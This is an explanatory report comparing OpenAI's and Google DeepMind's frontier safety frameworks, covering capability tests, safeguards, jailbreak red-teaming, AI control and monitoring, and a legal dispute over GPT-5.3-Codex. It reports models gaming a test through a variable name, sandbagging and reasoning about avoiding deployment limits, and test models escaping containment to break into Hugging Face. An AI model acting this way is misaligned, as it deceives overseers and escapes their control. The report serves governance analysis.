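OpenAI found that Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but not High in AI self-improvement. For the High biological level, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It based the indicative threshold for three of them on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, it used the experts' consensus answers.

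| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. Astra refused some questions in these tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound. Astra crossed the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test only with this adjustment. The method is cautious, but it does not show how many of the refused questions Astra could have answered.

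OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, but noted that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. It was also considering retiring the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, since models might now score too high for either to be informative.

Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all four tests for the Critical biological level, which involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave. The thresholds were preliminary, and for three of them OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, the model had to find the only protein in a set of five that would bind to a target, and some earlier versions of Astra worked out from a variable name in the test environment that there was only one.

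The cybersecurity assessment shows why OpenAI wanted deep dives as well as automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training, and in one task it recalled a different flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

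OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular obtained somewhat different results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still drew the more cautious conclusion from this mixed evidence and placed Astra at Critical.

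### The safeguards findings for Astra

OpenAI identified two main ways Astra could lead to severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it to attack hardened systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. For misuse by a person, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, sabotage of industrial equipment and a break-in that cost the financial system billions of dollars. For biology, it considered three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shared the details only with selected outsiders.

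The layered defences included training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen conversations, account bans and special access for vetted users. OpenAI built on the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had expected to in the framework, but could not copy all of them. One type of classifier detects dangerous content from patterns in a model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one.

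OpenAI also used a capability benchmark, ExploitBench, in a new way. When red-teamers found a possible jailbreak, OpenAI assessed how far it got past the rules, then used the benchmark to check how much of its hacking skill the model kept when jailbroken. Unlike the re-runs OpenAI had rejected in April 2025, this test measures what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards.

Known jailbreaks produced no qualifying attacks on ExploitBench. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though the testers could see how different layers of the safeguards responded. This result is useful, but its strength depends on the testers' time and skill.

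External biological testing gave more mixed results. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. OpenAI argued that an attacker would need repeated help with many steps, so it was less worried about a single answer that got past one layer. Anthropic had made the same assumption for Claude Opus 4, and it is just as important to OpenAI's conclusion.

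Under trust-based access, whether a model completes a request depends on the user as well as the model. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept attacks, which security staff use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI therefore needs evidence that vetting works and that attackers cannot take over a trusted account. It requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using the programme.

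### GPT-6.2 and changes in the safeguards

OpenAI kept the same division in later system cards. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model tested on medicinal chemistry and genomics, separates "Preparedness Evaluations" from "Safeguards". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate headings for capabilities and safeguards under a single Preparedness Assessment.

OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for also acknowledging that Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it released. The 2025 framework requires only security controls at that level, but OpenAI also included a threat model for self-improvement in the safeguards part of the card.

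Safeguards can also get worse while capabilities barely change, as happened with GPT-6.2. OpenAI reported that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, and it adjusted what they would refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. But an early version with its classifiers turned off rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. Earlier test models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused more often with their classifiers off.

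SecureBio could locate the problem because it tested the same model with different sets of safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused the screening-evasion task, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request on that task even with the classifiers off.

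### A Critical model under version 2

In May 2026, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced a rewrite in August but had not replaced the April 2025 version when it released Astra. Its September post on Astra still linked to that version.

Under version 2, OpenAI still had to specify what would meet a Critical standard of protection. In its September post, OpenAI described the protections it had added for Astra and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same test it uses for High models.

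The post described measures for one model in one category, and OpenAI published this description together with its finding that the measures were sufficient. Outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare them with. The post might still count as the missing specification, since version 2 does not say what form the specification should take. The vagueness that Stein-Perlman had criticised allowed OpenAI to find its safeguards sufficient at a higher level of danger without first saying how much stronger they had to be.

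## OpenAI's misalignment safeguards report and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports deal mainly with people who misuse a model, but a model could also cause severe harm without anyone asking it to. For some models, the 2025 framework therefore calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report, in which OpenAI argues that the model will not cause severe harm on its own. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply.

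### The five claims

To make this argument, OpenAI has to identify the plausible ways in which a misaligned model could get around human control and cause severe harm. It must then answer each with at least one of five claims:

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Evidence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful tasks by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
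| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations without instructions, and shows few signs of deception | Red-teamers' attempts to provoke harmful actions; records of past use |
| Instruction alignment | The model understands and follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions | Tests in which red-teamers train a hostile agent, or pose as one, to see whether the monitors catch it |
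| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Attacks on the system's protections |

The claim that a model lacks autonomy is a capability finding. The framework lists possible safeguards for each claim, and the entry for this one is "Not applicable, as this involves capability evaluation". OpenAI could therefore complete a misalignment safeguards report using only the kind of evidence that belongs in a Capabilities Report, without adding any safeguard. The report would then have the usual weaknesses of an inability argument, including the risk that the model hid its abilities during testing.

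The architecture claim also depends partly on the model's capabilities. OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the security controls. If it can't, the real controls are probably strong enough for that model, but a more capable model would need new tests.

Testing a model's abilities or attacking its filters can't establish its value alignment or instruction alignment, because both concern what the model tends to do. OpenAI acknowledged that many of the techniques on its list needed further research. In an April 2025 post for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but found the proposed safeguards worryingly inadequate.

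### Two passages on when the safeguards apply

OpenAI set out the requirement in two tables. One covers the tracked categories, which have High and Critical thresholds. The other covers "research categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. One of these is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

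| | Tracked categories table | Research categories table |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High capability in cybersecurity | High or Critical capability in any tracked category |
| Requirement | Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard | A "misalignment" safeguards report |
| Setting | Large-scale internal deployment | Not stated |
| Role of long-range autonomy | Appears in the description of the risk, but not in the requirement | The requirement is a "potential response" to it |

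The two passages conflict even apart from the question of autonomy. For a model that is High only in biology, the research categories table would require a misalignment safeguards report, while the tracked categories table would require only security controls and safeguards against misuse. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman thought cybersecurity was the only category that triggered misalignment safeguards. If the broader wording applied literally, OpenAI would have needed a report starting in July 2025, when it first treated a product as High in biology.

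### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that can work through long tasks with software tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity and the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

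The safeguards part of the card is mostly about misuse. In a note on internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had meant to require them only when a model had that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

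OpenAI would have found it hard to write the report. It had begun monitoring internal use of its Codex models five months earlier, but the monitoring ran separately from the model's work and could not stop an action before it happened. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring would be inadequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it took the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. OpenAI also had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

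The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026) reported the exchange for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An OpenAI spokesperson was "confident in our compliance" and said that substitute tests and internal experts, including the SAG, had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

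### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's interpretation draws on how its tracked categories table matches safeguards to particular risks. For High cybersecurity, one risk is that criminals could carry out many more attacks. Another is that a model with long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's own controls. Misalignment safeguards address the second risk, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that they are unnecessary for a model without long-range autonomy.

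The research categories table supports OpenAI's position more clearly. It lists the misalignment report as a response to long-range autonomy, and under a nearby entry, OpenAI must make its safeguards withstand a "discovered" ability to undermine them. Both entries make most sense as steps to take once testers find the relevant ability.

But the requirement for High cybersecurity models mentions only large-scale internal deployment as a condition, though OpenAI could have added autonomy. The list of five claims is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's interpretation. One of them is that the model lacks autonomy, and OpenAI could hardly ever use that claim if only models with long-range autonomy needed misalignment safeguards.

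The text therefore supports the Midas Project's interpretation more strongly on cybersecurity, although OpenAI's interpretation fits the research categories table better when the table is read alone. In practice, the two interpretations differ on the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, whereas under its own interpretation OpenAI needed no report until it had reason to think the model was autonomous.

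In the same system card, OpenAI also treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The framework does not require the same caution for research categories such as long-range autonomy, but a company without good tests will find little evidence of an ability whether or not the model has it.

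The evidence OpenAI had on the model's long-range autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI's own testers noted signs of improved autonomy over long tasks. But the model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests, which required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, which hours of searching for software flaws would not demonstrate.

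Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging machine-learning work when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that gains in sabotage ability could weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to cause harm. It found little deception overall, but the model sometimes underperformed on purpose, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. These results would have complicated a claim about value alignment as well as one about autonomy. But the sabotage tasks were short and simple, and did not test whether the model could escape detection in real research.

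### What SB 53 makes binding

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the dispute over OpenAI's policy also concerns a possible legal violation. The law applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade human control. They must also describe how they protect their models from theft.

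The law requires companies to follow the framework they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. It largely lets them choose their safeguards, and they can change their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A regulator would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had broken that promise.

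Gallagher points out in The Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the standards under government oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the best safeguards.

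A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, rather than the Preparedness Framework. The new framework includes risk levels for loss of control, but OpenAI describes most of that scheme as exploratory. The framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight, and does not require a misalignment safeguards report.

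OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond current law. But since May, OpenAI could fail to write a misalignment safeguards report without necessarily violating the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. Gallagher reports that Anthropic had already made a similar division by publishing a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

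### The July 2026 complaint

OpenAI's defence became harder to sustain in July 2026, when models it was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. They reportedly worked for days without human direction. In the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston's response. If OpenAI had not needed the safeguards in February because its model lacked long-range autonomy, Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now"?

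Nolan also asked OpenAI whether the models had reached the Critical level. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

Johnston's argument is strong because it accepts OpenAI's own interpretation. A High cybersecurity model that could act alone for days seems to meet both conditions OpenAI set out in February. The incident shows a weakness in waiting for evidence of autonomy, because a company without a good test may not learn that its model is autonomous until something goes wrong. However, the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

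OpenAI could still argue that the requirement did not cover the July models, because they were taking a test and the framework mentions "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase it does not define. If the phrase excludes testing, even a complete misalignment safeguards report might not have covered the test where the incident began. In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

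### Official action

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The official actions made public later in the year focused on the Hugging Face incident, not GPT-5.3-Codex. In early August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). State attorneys general (2026) also asked OpenAI to preserve documents and wrote that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

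Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened a formal investigation in September. The California Attorney General announced a subpoena around the end of that month in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

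The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint could still include an argument based on SB 53, because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the state could sue without first settling what the Preparedness Framework meant.

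California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. The state still has to prove these claims, but the last one points to a drawback of assessing capabilities separately. When OpenAI tests a model without its refusals, it depends much more on containment and monitoring to prevent harm.

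In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed that the law require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as warning that the costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

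### Changes since the dispute

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the disputed wording. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

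This is much closer to the oversight claim than the monitoring OpenAI described in February was. But the oversight claim requires OpenAI to prevent harm as well as detect it, and a fast model could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI therefore also needs the architecture claim. In August, it strengthened the isolation of its research systems from the internet and from each other.

The disagreement about autonomy mattered less for GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI's approach to Critical models must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models, with or without a separate finding of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's September post on Astra covered alignment and monitoring as well as protection against cyber abuse, and the system card covered harm that the model might cause on its own. The disagreement remains unresolved for models that are High but not Critical in cybersecurity.

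The Frontier Governance Framework did not include the clarification OpenAI had promised in February, and OpenAI released Astra without rewording the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The measures include isolated environments for research and, for internal deployment, alignment tests and close monitoring.

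## Google DeepMind's capability assessment and safety case

Google DeepMind assesses a model's capabilities and its safeguards at different stages. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must give its approval before release. The company developed this procedure over four versions of its framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, but it has never required a pair of reports like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

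### Mitigation levels in 2024

In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) set seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach one if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another if it could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

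It also drew up two scales of protection. One, from 0 to 4, covered theft of the weights. The other covered deployment:

| Level | Deployment measures |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary safety training and filters |
| 1 | The usual industry safeguards, aimed at the dangerous ability, with periodic red-teaming |
| 2 | A safety case that sets a target for the safeguards, and a red team that confirms they meet it before release |
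| 3 | High confidence that nobody can reach the ability at all, which the company called an open research problem |

At level 2, the safety case came before the final tests and set the goal for the safeguards, which was to keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance. In later versions, the company uses the test results in its safety case to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not have to set a target beforehand.

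Google DeepMind had not yet decided what level of protection each critical capability level (CCL) needed, so it had not committed to writing a safety case for any particular capability. If a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

### A safety case for every misuse level

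In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the deployment scale with a single procedure for all misuse CCLs. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the company believed every critical capability warranted a thorough process. Staff had to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. A corporate governance body then had to find the safety case adequate before the model became generally available. A more limited release did not need this approval.

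In the same version, Google DeepMind (2025) weakened its promise to pause, stating that its response to insufficient protections "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such statement but still forbid external deployment until the governance body approves it.

The company also proposed two kinds of safety case for models that might deliberately undermine human control. One would argue that a model was incapable of doing so. The other would argue that automated monitoring would catch any attempt, and red-teamers would test that claim. Google DeepMind therefore used the term "safety case" for both capability and safeguards arguments, which Anthropic divided between its two reports.

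### Internal deployment and expected harm

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the use of safety cases. For misuse CCLs, the governance body had to approve the safety case before any external deployment, not only before general release. For CCLs in machine learning research, it also had to approve the safety case before large-scale internal deployment. Google was concerned that a model able to speed up AI research might be better at undermining human control, and that the company would have more reason to use it widely.

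Google, like OpenAI, did not define "large-scale". In April 2026 it changed the condition to "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning uses, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. A small team using a model for such work would now need approval, while employees across the company could probably use the same model to draft emails without approval.

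Version 3.0 also changed what the thresholds measure. Under version 2.0, a model reached one cyber CCL if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Under version 3.0, it had to add expected harm at a severe scale. The new threshold is closer to what Google wants to prevent, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

### A misuse level under version 3.1

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, divides the work into five stages: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without appropriate safeguards.

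Google compares a new frontier model's abilities with the CCLs before first deploying the model externally. It repeats this assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body decides that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL.

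The main tests are called early warning evaluations. Testers give the model suitable tools and extra computing power to account for what others might build with it. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, testers also remove the model's refusals, but Google DeepMind's framework does not explicitly require this.

Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL to allow for progress between assessments. For example, if a model reached the cyber CCL at 80 points on a test and Google's models gained at most 10 points between assessments, an alert threshold of 70 would give enough warning. If gains rose to 15 points, a model that scored 69 could pass 80 before its next assessment, so Google would need to lower the threshold or test more often. The real thresholds can also draw on expert judgement.

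When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and prepares a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards, but if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold instead. This could correct a badly placed threshold, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has reached it.

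If the model has reached the CCL, Google develops safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, user verification and jailbreak patching. It tests them with automated evaluations and red-teaming, then writes a residual risk assessment. The assessment can cover how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is, how many people will have access, what other public models can do and how often similar misuse has occurred.

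Google's baseline without generative AI therefore applies only to the CCL. As under OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the threshold and still need fewer safeguards because a rival had already released a similar model with weak safeguards.

Google supplements the residual risk assessment with a safety case, an argument that the severe risks linked to the CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. The governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before external deployment. After release, Google may revise the safeguards and the safety case in response to incidents or other monitoring results, and it must send material changes to the safety case back to the governance body.

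The safety case has a smaller role in version 3.1 than in version 3.0, where the whole assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case. It now supplements a broader assessment that Google also uses for less dangerous models.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Those less dangerous models have reached a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a new kind of threshold for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. They need a residual risk assessment and the governance body's approval before external deployment, but no safety case. Google set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own situation).

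The second TCL has almost the same wording as a CCL in version 3.0. A model reaches it when it has enough stealth and awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google had called the earlier CCL illustrative and had set no conditions for accepting the risk. Google made the level sound less serious by renaming it a TCL, but also added a procedure, including periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use. Google can accept the risk if it judges that its safeguards are good enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

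Google also dropped a higher level from version 3.0. That level covered models that could undermine human control even while people or software monitored their reasoning. Google had never found a safeguard for it and had described the problem as future work.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the TCLs because they make Google manage risks earlier. But it points out that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm, which is all that separates the CBRN TCL from the CCL. The safety case requirement therefore depends on an undefined distinction. The paper also finds the stealth threshold vague, since Google does not say which tests would decide whether a model had reached it.

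### Comparison with the two reports

The table compares the three companies' rules for misuse.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability findings | Capability Report | Capabilities Report | Critical capability assessment, with no named report |
| Safeguards findings | Safeguards Report | Safeguards Report | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at a CCL |
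| What the safeguards document must show | The safeguards meet a standard | The remaining risk is low enough for the deployment | The added likelihood of harm from the deployment is acceptable |
| Security of the weights | A separate Safeguards Report | Part of the Safeguards Report, with a list of required practices | A recommended security level for each CCL, assessed separately |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person, advised by the SAG | "The appropriate governance function" |

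Google's safety case is closer to OpenAI's Safeguards Report than to Anthropic's. Both concern the risk of a particular deployment, allow for how many people will have access, and end in a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable rather than whether a standard has been met. OpenAI is more specific than Google about what the document must contain, including the limitations of the evidence. Google lists considerations that a safety case may draw on, but requires none of them.

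Google's capability assessment differs more from Anthropic's. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, while Google's framework treats a model as acceptable if the assessment "indicates" that it has reached no CCL or TCL. But in a 2025 report on one of its models, Google wrote that if it cannot rule out a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations. This is close to Anthropic's burden of proof, but version 3.1 of Google's framework does not make it a general rule.

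Google uses security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. In April 2026 it raised its recommendation for misuse CCLs from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic had relaxed its requirements on insiders a year earlier. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

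These are recommendations for the whole industry. Google can accept weaker security if it considers this adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same level of protection, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### How much Google borrowed

The evidence that Google borrowed from Anthropic or OpenAI is weak. Version 3.1 lists Anthropic's policy updates and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among its references, alongside material from METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum. Google cites them as part of a "broader conversation" that informed its framework, but doesn't connect any particular feature to any of them. OpenAI, by contrast, named the two reports in a footnote and acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic.

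Google DeepMind could not have borrowed its capability tests, its separate scales for security and deployment, or its optional safety case from Anthropic's reports, because it had all three in May 2024, five months before Anthropic introduced the reports. Anthropic's 2023 policy is a more plausible influence on the May 2024 version, since the two had very similar testing intervals. Google DeepMind made the safety case a general requirement four months after Anthropic's reports appeared, but it gave a different reason in its announcement, and both companies could have drawn on the same research on safety cases.

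### Gemini 2.5

Google first had difficulty publishing its findings on time. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short public account of a model's tests and limits. This appeared to break promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul, Google had pledged to be open with the public about its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. When Google published the card, an AI governance expert criticised it as meager, according to Fortune.

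Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, reached the alert thresholds for both cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL, but later concluded that it had not. Version 2.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in force when Google released Deep Think, required a safety case for a model that reached a CCL but had no explicit rule for a model that might have reached one.

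### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025 Google published a fuller account of its next main model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found no CCL reached:

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, but generally too little new or detailed information | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set, and none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish | Reached |
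| Harmful manipulation | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models | Not reached |
| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but still well below the threshold overall | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None given |

For cybersecurity, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase of an attack had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could automate. These estimates helped Google translate challenge scores into savings for an attacker. They are rough because Google worked with only one or two experts on each attack.

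Google assessed the model's CBRN weapons capabilities with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming. It ran the full set on an earlier, similar version of the model and only limited tests on the final one. Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but gave little help to others and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories measured how much AI models helped novices. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the new model.

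Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached a few months earlier, though it was not clearly weaker in biology. It did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, and its score on a set of difficult virology questions did not change significantly. Google attributed the new result to version 3.0 of its framework, which it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. The old threshold may well have been too low, but because the measure changed, readers can't tell from these alert results whether Google's models are becoming more dangerous.

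Google reported no significant gain in manipulation over earlier models, but the CCL's baseline is a world without generative AI. Each model in a series could be only slightly more manipulative than the last, and the latest could still be far above that baseline.

Google kept its safeguards against both weapons and cyberattacks in place as a precaution, and judged that the cybersecurity safeguards substantially reduced the risk. Since the model had reached no CCL, the framework did not require a safety case to support that judgement. Google took the same position on cybersecurity for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises Google's card as reporting that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that mitigations remained active.

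### Gemini 4

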